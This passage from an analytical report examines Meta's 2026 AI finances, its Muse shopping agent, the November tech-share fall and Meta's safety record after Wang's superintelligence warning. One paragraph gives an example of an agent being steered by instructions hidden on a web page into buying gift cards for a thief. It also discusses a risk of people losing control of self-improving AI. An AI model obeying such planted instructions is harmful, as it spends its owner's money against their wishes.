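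Still, the results matter because Wang's case for self-improving AI starts from a model's success at the hardest research. If his inference is sound, the labs whose models had already produced such work were closer than Meta to automating AI research. Meta's rank is no reason to dismiss his warning, because he was mainly describing what a rival had done and what it might lead to, and he could do that accurately while working at a company that was behind.

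### Use is a separate question

The Muse agent reached the top of Apple's App Store in September, a month before Muse Wonder came out, so people were downloading the agent in large numbers before Meta had its best models. Meta planned to bring Muse Wonder to the agent later, starting with paying subscribers. App Store rank mostly reflects recent downloads and is a poor measure of how many people keep using an app, but the agent's rank suggests that Meta did not trail in attracting users. Bill Nguyen, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, told Forlini that Meta had caught up "way faster than I thought" and might win the consumer race.

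A large gap on the index may also matter less to ordinary users than to researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is worth using for very difficult, complex or long tasks, but for most purposes he finds it not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which scored several points lower. An agent can book a table or plan a run without being able to solve problems in theoretical physics, as long as it remembers what its owner likes and finishes the job, which Meta says it built Muse Wonder to do.

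## What Meta earns and spends on AI

Meta's income does not depend on reaching superintelligence first. Advertising brought in nearly 98% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the AI that makes those ads profitable is far less capable than the kind Wang warned about. But Meta planned to spend about $140 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment, and it will probably need new income to earn a good return on all of it. It hopes to get some of that income from the Muse agent.

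### The third-quarter results

Meta (2026) reported that its revenue for July to September was 26% higher than a year earlier. The table's figures for capital expenditure and free cash flow come from *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

| $ billion | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 64.6 |
| Costs and expenses | 30.7 | 51.6 |
| Operating income | 20.5 | 13.0 |
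| Operating margin | 40% | 20% |
| Net income | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | −2.1 |

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion, or 97.6% of the revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Everything else Meta sells, including headsets and subscriptions, brought in about $1.5 billion.

Net income more than tripled, but two large charges make the comparison misleading. A one-off tax charge of $15.9 billion had eliminated most of the profit a year earlier, and in 2026 Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for its settlement with US states over harm to teenagers. Without these charges, net income would have been about $19 billion in both quarters.

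The legal charge also explains most of the fall in operating income, but not all of the fall in the margin. Gerut puts operating income without the charge at $22.9 billion, about 35% of revenue and well below the 40% of a year earlier. Excluding the charge, costs rose 36% while revenue rose 26%. Meta (2026) had told investors in January that infrastructure, including rented cloud capacity and depreciation, would account for most of the year's growth in expenses. Meanwhile, its workforce shrank from 78,865 people at the end of 2025 to 66,775 at the end of September (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

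The strain is clearer in the cash figures. When Meta buys a chip, it pays at once but deducts the cost from profit gradually, over the years it expects to use the chip. Free cash flow is the cash from running the business minus capital expenditure, so it reflects the whole cost immediately. Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in cash in the quarter, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), and the company spent $34.9 billion on equipment and buildings.

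Hsiao (2026), in *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out*, concludes that advertising was still growing fast enough to pay for the investment. This was narrowly true over the first nine months of the year, when operations brought in $96.9 billion and capital expenditure took about $86 billion, but most of the surplus came from the first quarter.

Meta said that investment would stay high after 2026 but set no spending target for 2027, EconoTimes reports. The only 2027 figure 杨 gives is for Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Meta expects the division's loss to narrow from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027. It plans to move some of the division's investment into AI, but the $3–4 billion reduction in the loss is less than 3% of Meta's capital expenditure for 2026.

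Legal costs could easily cancel that saving. On the day of the results, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal.

### How AI already earns money in advertising

Meta's ad auction relies on predictions of how likely each person is to buy, so better predictions make each ad worth more.

Suppose a shoe shop will pay $30 for each sale. Of 2,000 people, half have a 2% chance of buying after they see its ad, and the other half would never buy. If the software cannot tell them apart, it shows the ad to 1,000 people at random. The shop makes about ten sales and pays Meta $300, or 30 cents per ad. If the software can tell them apart, it shows the ad to the 1,000 who might buy. The shop makes about twenty sales and pays $600, or 60 cents per ad. The price of an ad doubles, but the shop is willing to pay it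 because each sale still costs $30. Meta can also show the other 1,000 people ads that suit them better.

Similar software chooses the posts and videos in people's feeds. If it chooses well, people stay longer and Meta can show them more ads. In the third quarter, the number of ads rose by 10% and the average price by 14%. Together, these increases account for growth of about 25%, nearly all of the rise in advertising revenue. The number of people using Meta's apps each day rose by only 3%, so most of the extra ads went to existing users.

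Meta credited AI with helping on both counts but did not specify how much of the growth it caused. Ad prices also rise when advertisers have more money to spend, and Meta's figures do not separate the two effects. Meta said advertisers who followed its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5% more sales or other results at the same cost per result, and raised their ad spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that did not follow them. The comparison probably overstates the assistant's effect somewhat, since businesses that are keen to grow may be more likely both to follow its advice and to spend more.

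*Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) quoted the analyst Debra Aho Williamson's summary of the business, "advertising is the foundation; AI is the growth engine". Revenue had grown by 26% in that 2025 quarter too. The much larger investment of 2026 had therefore not sped up growth by the autumn, although maintaining the same percentage requires a larger increase in revenue each year.

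Little of this requires a frontier model. To predict whether someone will buy running shoes, Meta needs records of what billions of people have watched, clicked and bought, and a model that can process them quickly and cheaply. Even a far more capable model would be of little use without those records.

General models do help Meta's business in minor ways. MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) credits Muse Spark and an upgraded Meta AI assistant with double-digit increases in engagement. Weekly conversations between customers and Meta's AI agents for businesses also rose from about one million to more than ten million. These gains came six months before Meta released what it calls its first frontier model.

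### How the spending forecast grew

In October 2025 Meta indicated that its capital expenditure for 2026, mostly on AI, would exceed $100 billion, according to Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*. Meta raised the bottom of its forecast range from $115 billion in January 2026 to $125 billion in April, $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. The top stayed at $145 billion from April.

Meta spent $72.2 billion in 2025. Compared with that figure, the October forecast was 87% higher at the bottom of its range and twice as high at the top.

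Some of the increase bought no extra computing power. When Meta (2026) raised the forecast in April, it mainly cited higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data centre costs for later years. Companies that want to build AI quickly have to buy chips at the same time as their competitors. Gerut cites a forecast from Melissa Otto of S&P Global that technology companies would spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Meta's share for 2026 would be about 18%.

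Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so its forecast left $49–59 billion for the last three months of the year. Even the lower figure would be 40% more than it spent in the third quarter. Meta expected fourth-quarter revenue, usually its highest of the year, to be $73–76 billion, but free cash flow will probably be negative again.

The effect on reported profit was much smaller. In July Meta (2026) expected total expenses of $165–169 billion for the year. In October it raised that range by $10 billion, to $175–179 billion, and the increase is almost exactly the size of the legal settlement. Most of the cost of the equipment bought in 2026 will reduce profit in later years, whether or not the Muse models have paying customers by then.

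### Committing the money before seeing the models

Meta made the commitment without knowing whether the new division could build good models. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab". He was building capacity early in case AI advanced sooner than expected, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* (2025). Muse Spark, the division's first model, came out six months later.

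Zuckerberg's question to Wang about whether the bet would work, which he recalled on the Cheeky Pint podcast, was therefore serious, even if he mentioned the sum offhand.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, was more worried. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports Wang's recollection that Li took him aside many times at a gathering of executives in Hawaii at the end of 2025 and told him that if the model failed, it would be "very, very bad in financial terms". This is Wang's version of a private conversation, told after the models had turned out well, so he had some reason to dramatize it, but the amounts involved make her concern easy to believe.

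According to Wang, Li's condition was that the model "has to be good", not that it had to be the best or that Meta had to reach superintelligence first. This is a sensible standard for a finance chief, because a good model can support products for billions of people, and without one Meta would have had a lot of expensive equipment and little to run on it.

Even then, Meta could have recovered some of its spending by using the chips for ad ranking or renting them out at a premium. These options protect Meta if its own models fail, as long as demand for AI stays high. They help much less if demand falls everywhere, because rents would fall too and Meta would still have to record the depreciation.

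Wang had advised Zuckerberg since April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed. Two days after a 44-minute phone call, he sent Zuckerberg a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position, which included relying on a small number of exceptional people. By November 2026 he had spent a year responsible for making one of the largest corporate investments in the world pay off. If he had wanted only to protect that investment, he would have had little reason to tell the public that people might lose control of the technology.

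### What the Muse agent does

Meta launched the Muse agent in the United States on 8 September 2026. A user can ask it to write and send an email or find a good price, and it makes a plan and carries it out once the user approves. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each agent has its own secure computer with a browser, works across its user's apps, and learns from their conversations. A second agent, Sentinel, checks that the first does nothing the user has not approved. At launch the agent ran on Muse Spark, according to Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026).

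The basic version of the agent is free, and Meta priced its two paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. The Muse Charm is Meta's dedicated device for the agent. Hardware has been a poor business for Meta so far. Reality Labs lost $4.1 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Meta has promised to keep people's conversations with the agent away from advertising. The promise may help people trust the agent with their private lives, but it also stops Meta from using the conversations to improve advertising, its main source of income. While Meta keeps the promise, the agent has to earn money in some other way.

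Meta's agent could take money away from its advertising. A person who scrolls through Instagram may see an ad for a coat and buy it. If that person asks an agent to find a coat, an ad may have no chance to change the decision. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when the agent completes a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Some of those fees would be new income, but some would replace what businesses now pay for ads.

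### How many people use it

The app became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store within ten days of its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). Witman cites the research company Sensor Tower, which estimates that people downloaded the app more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks.

On 21 October Zuckerberg said that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent in the first six weeks. He estimated that about a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million, used it on a typical day. The number of downloads matches this figure only by coincidence, because it counts installations up to late September rather than people using the agent on a single day in October.

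None of these figures measures how many customers pay. An account is free, and many people try a new app once out of curiosity. A quarter returning on a typical day is still a good sign for such a new product, because most people do not need to book or buy something every day.

John Collison, the host of Cheeky Pint, told Zuckerberg that, according to third-party reports, the agent might be the fastest-growing AI app yet. He did not say which apps the reports compared or over what period. Collison also co-founded Stripe, a payments company that had to raise its credit limits to keep up with the agent's purchases, so he has a commercial interest in agents that shop.

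Meta's older apps had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter, about 1,450 times as many as the agent. The comparison is a little unfair because the older apps are available almost worldwide, while the agent was then limited to two countries. The agent reached Britain in November, with support for local retailers and travel services, according to *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026). British users could also reach it through WhatsApp, so Meta doesn't have to persuade them to install another app.

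### Shops that cooperate and shops that refuse

Zuckerberg said in October that shopping was the most common use of the agent and that the average purchase was above $200. Much of the agent's value therefore depends on which shops it can use. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reports that some retail experts regard such agents as a "natural evolution from search".

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant less than two weeks after its launch. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the agent, and cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also has a commercial reason to block it. If people shop through agents, the company that runs the agent has the relationship with the customer, and Amazon becomes little more than a warehouse competing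 on price.

A more intelligent model would not solve this problem, because Amazon can block an agent however intelligent it is. Meta needs agreements with shops. In October it was promoting a shared standard for shopping agents, according to a headline in Digitimes, which also published Hsiao's article.

The agent also chooses from a narrower range of shops than its users might expect. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, describes an instruction file for the agent reported by the publication State of Brand. The file limits the agent to checking three online shops per request and requires it to include well-known merchants among its top suggestions. Inside the chat, users can buy only products in Meta's own catalogue.

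These rules may be reasonable ways to save compute and avoid fraudulent shops. But they fit poorly with Zuckerberg's promise of an agent that serves its owner's goals, because the agent would never show its owner a cheaper coat from a fourth shop. They also give merchants a reason to list their products with Meta, which would help Meta collect its fees.

If OpenAI's rival agent, Dots, can do much the same, people will probably choose between the two on price, convenience and trust, and Meta will find it harder to charge for a subscription.

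### How many subscribers would pay for the equipment

The agent would need about 117 million subscribers on the $20 plan, each paying $240 a year, to pay for Meta's investment by itself. This assumes that Meta spends $140 billion in 2026 and spreads the cost of the equipment evenly over five years, at $28 billion a year.

That is nearly twelve times the number of people who had set up an account by late October, including free users, and nearly a third of the population of the United States and Canada. But it is only about 3% of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps every day, so Meta could conceivably reach that number if the agent succeeded worldwide at American prices.

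Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Yearly cost to cover | Who subscribes | Subscribers needed |
|---|---|---|
| $28 billion | Everyone on the $20 plan | 117 million |
| $28 billion | One in ten on the $100 plan, the rest on the $20 plan | 83 million |
| $28 billion | Everyone on the $100 plan | 23 million |
| $140 billion | Everyone on the $20 plan | 583 million |

The last row is there because Meta expects to keep investing heavily. If it spent $140 billion every year, each year's purchases would add $28 billion to the annual cost, until the total reached $140 billion in the fifth year. The five-year lifetime is only a rough estimate, since chips may become outdated sooner and buildings last much longer.

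The calculation overstates the agent's costs by including equipment that also runs Meta's ads, feeds and research, but it leaves out electricity, staff and the compute that free users consume. Digitimes reported in October that the agent was limited by compute and no longer by demand.

Meta's running costs depend heavily on which model it uses. At the average costs per task on Artificial Analysis' index, a $20 subscription would pay for about three tasks a month with Muse Wonder or about 140 with Muse Ember. It could pay for far more in practice, because everyday errands are much easier than the index's tasks and Meta does not pay its own list prices. But the fiftyfold difference suggests that Meta will want to use its best model only when a cheaper one would fail.

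Fees on purchases would not easily fill the gap either. Meta has not said how much it will charge, but a 5% fee would bring in $10 on a $200 purchase. Meta would then need 2.8 billion such purchases a year to collect $28 billion. Each of October's 2.5 million daily users would have to make about three a day.

At the third-quarter rate, Meta's advertising brings in about $252 billion a year. If all ten million people with an account had paid $20 a month, Meta would have received $2.4 billion a year from them, as much as it earns from ads in three and a half days. EconoTimes notes that Meta gave no revenue figure for the agent.

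To cover $28 billion a year from ads, Meta would need AI to raise its advertising revenue by about 11%. Third-quarter ad revenue was about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of $52 billion at a yearly rate. If AI caused a little over half of that increase, better advertising could already pay for the equipment bought in 2026, before other costs. That is plausible, but Meta has not published the figures needed to check it. Advertising alone is much less likely to support $140 billion of new equipment every year, because that would eventually cost more than half of current ad revenue.

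### Which parts of the business need a frontier model

Nearly all of Meta's income comes from advertising, which depends on good predictions. Meta could keep improving those predictions for years with models much less capable than frontier models, and a general slowdown in AI would not affect most of this income.

The free agent also needs a good model, but not necessarily the best one. It became popular while running on Muse Spark, people use it mostly for shopping, and its clearest limits in the autumn were compute and access to shops. It does need to be reliable, since a mistake can cost its owner $200, and to understand pictures and video. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that Meta trains its own models because the agent needs a particular mix of skills. That is a good reason for Meta to train its own models, but they don't have to be the most capable in the world to meet that need.

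A frontier model matters much more for the $100 plan and for Meta's intended sales of Muse Wonder Full to businesses. Someone who pays for help with difficult programming can compare models and switch to a better or cheaper one within days. Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in that market in November, but it earned very little there. Its apps' revenue from all sources other than advertising was about $1.1 billion in the third quarter, and much of that came from things other than AI.

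Zuckerberg's larger plans depend almost entirely on frontier AI. An AI that invents things around the clock for its owner would have to be far more capable than one that finds a coat. He also expects superintelligence to help run Meta better. These plans could justify spending $140 billion a year, but they had produced no income that Meta reported separately.

Meta also has a defensive reason to stay near the frontier. If another company built a much better personal agent, people might spend their time with it instead of on Instagram, and Meta would lose advertising revenue. This is probably the best commercial case for the investment, because the whole $252 billion is at stake. But it only requires Meta to keep up, not to be first. With 3.64 billion daily users, Meta can release a comparable agent some months after a rival without serious harm.

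Being first would matter commercially if one company's AI improved itself too quickly for others to catch up. That company might then take every market, including advertising. But Wang doubts that people could keep control in that case, so Meta could not count on keeping the profits.

Meta therefore has less financial need to race than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main business is selling models. It could accept a limit on the most capable models and still earn most of its present income, although it might have to wait longer for a return on its data centres. This makes Wang's warning less of a financial risk for Meta than for a company that sells little besides AI, and makes Zuckerberg's refusal to slow down harder to defend as a commercial necessity.

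## The market fall in the week of the warning

Wang posted his essay two days after the worst day of a bad week for American technology shares, and one day before their best day since April 2025. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 10% between 13 and 20 November and regained more than half of that on 23 November. There is no evidence that the essay moved the market or that Meta timed it to the market's moves. The fall still mattered to Meta because its plans depend partly on lenders and shareholders tolerating several more years of very heavy spending.

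### From Huang's resignation to his return

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Nvidia's shares closed more than 4% lower that day and the Nasdaq slipped 0.4%, according to The Brussels Times' *New York stock markets slip following Nvidia CEO's departure* (2026). Huang offered to return the following week, but the company refused. Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026) reports that the chairman told analysts on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

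Nvidia reported that evening that quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, above the roughly $109 billion Wall Street expected. Its forecast for the next quarter also beat expectations. The shares rose after hours, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reports that they lost the gain the next day. Investors were worried about whether AI companies could keep buying chips, which one quarter's sales could not show.

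Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in the largest public offering ever. The company sold them at $83 each, and the price rose to $115.10 before falling back. They still closed up 17%, according to 东方财富网's *周四热门美股、中概股收盘一览* (2026), but the wider market fell as they dropped from their peak. 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026) quotes the strategist Matt Maley, who suspected that investors had bought AI shares in anticipation of the debut and sold them once it had happened.

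The worst losses came on Friday 20 November. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The Nasdaq lost 5.3% and ended below its level at the start of the year. The S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, closed more than 10% below its record of 6 October, a drop that investors call a correction.

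Nvidia's board restored Huang on Sunday 22 November, the day of Wang's essay, and announced the decision on Monday. President Trump had lobbied for Huang's return. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, the largest one-day gain on record for any company, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026).

| Date | Event | Nasdaq close | Change |
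|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 13 November | Day after Huang's resignation | 25,136 | −0.9% |
| Tue 17 November | Nvidia's results, after the close | 24,328 | −3.2% over two days |
| Wed 18 November | Nvidia loses its after-hours gain | 24,430 | +0.4% |
| Thu 19 November | Anthropic's debut | 23,879 | −2.3% |
| Fri 20 November | Nvidia falls 14% | 22,618 | −5.3% |
| Sun 22 November | Wang's essay; board restores Huang | Market closed | |
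| Mon 23 November | Nvidia announces Huang's return | 24,090 | +6.5% |
| Tue 24 November | Nvidia falls 5.9% | 23,734 | −1.5% |

Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price of $83 on Tuesday, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) reports. AI shares dropped again on Wednesday, though the market recovered most of its early losses by the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

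### Fortune's two headlines

Lichtenberg's Fortune article about Wang has two headlines. The one for shared links places the warning in "the same week the Nasdaq wiped out its entire 2026 gain". The one on the page ends with "as the AI bubble refuses to pop".

Fortune published the article at 4:35 p.m. on Monday, just after trading ended. The Nasdaq had closed above Thursday's level, when it was still up for 2026, so it was up for the year again. The headline shown on shared links was therefore accurate about the previous week but out of date. Fortune may have written that headline before the rebound and then changed only the one on the page.

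Readers could take opposite lessons from the two versions. In one, an executive announces superintelligence while investors are losing faith in AI, and in the other, they are recklessly buying again. Lichtenberg claims no connection and points out that Wang "wasn't even posting about" Anthropic's debut or Huang.

### What analysts blamed

The market began falling well before Huang resigned, with four weekly losses in a row by 7 November (Ehsan, 2026, *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week*). His departure then made the fall much worse, especially for Nvidia. By Friday's close, Nvidia's shares had lost more than 40% since 6 October, and most of that loss came after 9 November.

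Many investors thought that AI companies were spending more than they could earn back. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, said the market was giving up the idea that AI could "continue to spend unlimited amounts of money", according to AsiaOne's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026). The midterm elections added to the fear, because candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction had won. Interest rates were also high, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise them again in December.

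Some of the spending is also circular. Condon (2026), in *Nvidia's comeback bet*, explains that Nvidia has helped customers afford its chips by agreeing to buy computing capacity from them. Suppose a data centre company buys $10 billion of chips and Nvidia agrees to rent $4 billion of computing from it. Nvidia records the full sale, but only $6 billion of it depends on demand from anyone other than Nvidia. If that outside demand disappears, Nvidia loses future sales and still owes the rent. Condon quotes the analyst Kathleen Brooks, who expected "more of the same" after Huang's return and wrote that the market loved it.

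None of the analysts in these reports blamed the fall on fear of superintelligence. They worried that AI would earn too little, while Wang worries that it will become too powerful. Both could be right. Many internet companies collapsed after 2000 even though the internet went on to change the economy, and a superintelligence might benefit its users far more than the shareholders who paid for it.

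Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, and they were lower still by Tuesday, when the proof was world news. Wang thought the proof marked the arrival of superintelligence, but it did not lead investors to pay more for shares in the company whose model had produced it.

### Meta's shares

Meta's shares had fallen before the market did. They lost about 15% in October, according to *Meta Platforms Aktie* (2026), a German market report, and closed at $610.15 on 6 November. By 10 November they had recovered to about $650, but Prior (2026) notes in *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Has Shed 20% From Its Peak* that this was still some 20% below their recent high, which must have been a little over $800. The Nasdaq did not come close to a 20% fall until 20 November.

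That week, Meta's shares moved much like those of other large technology companies. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each lost more than 1% on Tuesday 17 November, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股大型科技股收盘多数下跌，科技七巨头指数跌0.82%* (2026). On Friday, Meta's shares fell to their lowest price of the month. The table compares Thursday's fall with Monday's rebound, using figures from 财联社 and The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

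| | Thursday 19 November | Monday 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | −3.3% | +6.6% |
| Alphabet | −2.9% | +6.3% |
| Amazon | −3.9% | +3.5% |
| Nvidia | −3.3% | +31.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.3% | +6.5% |

*Meta擴大AI資本支出衝擊現金流 股價收跌3.27%* (方, 2026) attributes Meta's fall on Thursday mainly to its AI spending, along with large investors taking profits. But Amazon fell further that day, and Nvidia fell by the same amount, so the wider market fall probably caused most of Meta's loss. Concern about Meta's spending better explains October, when its shares fell much more than the market.

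### Whether the essay and the market affected each other

Wang's essay cannot have caused the fall, because he posted it after Friday's close. Investors could first react to it on Monday, when Meta's shares rose slightly more than Alphabet's and much more than Amazon's. This suggests that investors did not take the essay as bad news for Meta in particular. The Straits Times and Xinhua attribute Monday's rebound to Huang's return, and neither mentions Wang.

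This comparison could miss a small effect. Meta's and Alphabet's share price changes often differ by a percentage point or more even on an ordinary day, and Monday was far from ordinary. If Wang's essay had lowered Meta's shares by half a percent, nobody could have detected it in a 6.6% rise. The comparison also can't detect an effect on the whole industry, because that would have lowered Alphabet's shares too. Investors already feared that Democrats would regulate AI after the midterms, and the essay gave politicians such as Ansari another argument for doing so. This is the most plausible way it could have hurt AI shares, but there is no sign of it in the market reports.

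Part of Monday's rise is harder to explain. *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that traders in futures, which are contracts on where the indexes will stand later, were already betting on a recovery before Nvidia's announcement. They may have expected Huang to return, since Trump was still calling for it on Sunday night (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). Some investors also usually buy after seven days of losses. The essay is a much less likely reason for buying AI shares, since it predicted that people may lose control of AI.

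The proof is a much better explanation than the market fall for why Wang's essay appeared that weekend, since Alpöge had released the proof only two days before Wang wrote about it. Investors were losing confidence in AI, and Meta might have hoped to restore some of it by having an executive announce that superintelligence was arriving. But Wang praised a competitor's model and gave investors no reason to expect higher profits from Meta. No evidence from documents or witnesses indicates that Meta chose the date for any reason other than the proof.

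The coincidence is also not very surprising, because a warning on almost any weekend that month would have come close to a large market move. The Associated Press notes that AI shares had been prone to extreme reversals since the summer. Ehsan had already described the first week of November as the S&P 500's worst since April 2025, and the week before Wang's essay was worse still.

### Why a fall matters to Meta

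A company that borrows pays the interest rate on government bonds plus a premium for the risk that it will not repay. 方 reports that Meta's capital spending had led it to issue about $24 billion of bonds, and that S&P Global Ratings had given it a negative outlook, which means the agency may lower Meta's credit rating. A lower rating usually raises the premium.

Meta can easily afford a higher premium on what it has borrowed so far. One extra percentage point on $24 billion would cost $240 million a year, or about 0.4% of its 2025 net income. A fall in share prices can also lower the other part of its borrowing cost, the yield on government bonds. On 20 November investors moved money into government bonds for safety, and the yield on ten-year US bonds dropped from about 5.05% to 4.93%. Meta would face a more serious problem if lenders became unwilling to finance data centres at all, because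 in the third quarter its operations brought in less cash than it invested.

The lower share price also puts pressure on pay, because large technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, and the best AI researchers expect a lot of them. If Meta promised an engineer 1,250 shares when the price was $800, the award was worth $1 million. At $610 it is worth $762,500. To make up the difference, Meta would have to give the engineer about 390 more shares, which would slightly reduce every other shareholder's stake. Otherwise the engineer has more reason to consider an offer from a rival. Anthropic was a less tempting alternative that week because its own shares had fallen by more than a quarter within days of their peak.

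Meta had also planned to issue class C shares, which carry no votes and would let the company raise money or pay employees without weakening Zuckerberg's control. 方 reports that Meta suspended the plan because of a shareholder lawsuit in Delaware.

That control makes shareholders' patience less important at Meta than at most companies. Shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, so if they think he is spending too much, their main option is to sell. He could keep building through a long market slump as long as advertising brought in enough cash. But if ad revenue weakened at the same time, he would need to borrow just when lenders were most cautious.

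Huang's return did not remove the doubts about spending. James St. Aubin of Ocean Park Asset Management said it "doesn't answer the big questions investors were grappling with", according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026). Barclays analysts expected the risks to make building AI infrastructure "slower and more selective", but not to stop it.

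A slowdown of that kind could improve Meta's position. Condon writes that many AI companies, including Anthropic, make no profit and are using up cash quickly, so they would have to cut back before Meta did. Chips might also become cheaper if other buyers dropped out. Investors would then have slowed Meta's competitors without any agreement between the labs, while Meta could keep spending its advertising income to catch up.

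## What Meta has done about the danger Wang describes

Meta could keep building through a market slump, so it would slow down only by choice or because a law required it. In his reply to Jon Favreau, Wang gave two examples of Meta choosing caution: the delayed launch of Muse, and Zuckerberg's call for labs to put most of their compute into serving people. Meta did delay the product, but its models kept improving in the meantime. Zuckerberg's call addresses self-improving AI directly, though he has not specified what share of compute should go to serving people.

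Wang also wrote that Meta was "investing more in safety every day" and had "rigorous processes" for checking each step, Giella reports. Meta has a safety framework and a new board committee, and it is part of a White House accord, but few of its commitments are binding.

### The delayed launch of Muse

Wang's example refers to Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back, not the models of the same name. Meta released Muse Spark, the first of the models, on 8 April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and launched the agent five months later. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed the agent for several months, according to ABC News, so the company probably first meant to launch it in the spring or early summer.

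Zuckerberg explained the delay on 15 September, a week after the launch, in the post where he rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Business Times reports that engineers had used the time to work on safety and security, and that he was proud of the "security foundations" they had built. In early July, probably during the delay, he had described a different problem, which was that Meta's work on agents was not progressing as fast as he had hoped, according to the headline of Wheatley's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (2026).

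Both accounts can be true. An agent might obey an instruction to buy gift cards that a thief has hidden on a web page, which is a security failure, or it might order a coat in the wrong size, which is an ordinary mistake. Meta would not want to launch an agent that often did either, and better training could reduce both. Safety was probably part of the reason for the delay. But Zuckerberg had a motive to stress safety in September, when he was arguing that labs can restrain themselves, and his post does not establish that a finished agent was waiting only for safety checks.

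The delay also cost Meta little. Even if all ten million people who set up an agent in its first six weeks had paid $20 a month from the start, a three-month delay would have cost Meta $600 million, less than 1% of its revenue for one quarter. Meta's agent still reached the market before OpenAI's.

Meanwhile, Meta released three updates to Muse Spark in the two months before the agent's launch, and the last caught up with OpenAI on the tests then in use. In August Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" (Heath 2026, *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*). The delay is therefore good evidence that Meta will postpone a product that might harm its customers, but very weak evidence about whether it would slow the development of more capable AI, which is what Wang's warning concerns.

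### The call on compute

In his September post, Zuckerberg recommended that labs commit "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" instead of competing to build AI that improves itself. He called this "one of the best ways" to develop AI safely. Wang repeated the idea in November but changed "significant majority" to "vast majority". The difference could be large, since many people would call 60% a significant majority but would expect a vast majority to be nearer 90%.

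Neither man gave a figure. PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg's August essay also did not define the term or explain how anyone would verify the division of compute across independent companies.

The August version was looser in another way. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies must "collectively" build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while committing most of it to people's goals. If a lab used all of its 10 units of compute for self-improvement and cloud companies used all of their 30 units for customers, 75% of the total would go to customers. That would satisfy a collective rule even though the lab had devoted nothing to customers. The September post is easier to read as a rule for each lab, and Wang presented it that way when he said it applied to "all labs (including our own)".

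Heath read the August plan more as "a proposal to outbuild" the race than as an attempt to stop it. A rule about shares allows this, because compute for self-improvement can grow as long as everything else grows too. In October, Cheeky Pint described Meta as scaling its AI infrastructure past five gigawatts. At that size, a company that reserved 90% for customers would still have 500 megawatts for self-improvement, about half the power of Prometheus, the data centre where Meta trained Muse Wonder.

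Meta has not published how it divides its own compute. It may already satisfy the rule without changing anything, because it ranks ads and posts for 3.64 billion people a day and could count the compute used for that as serving them.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

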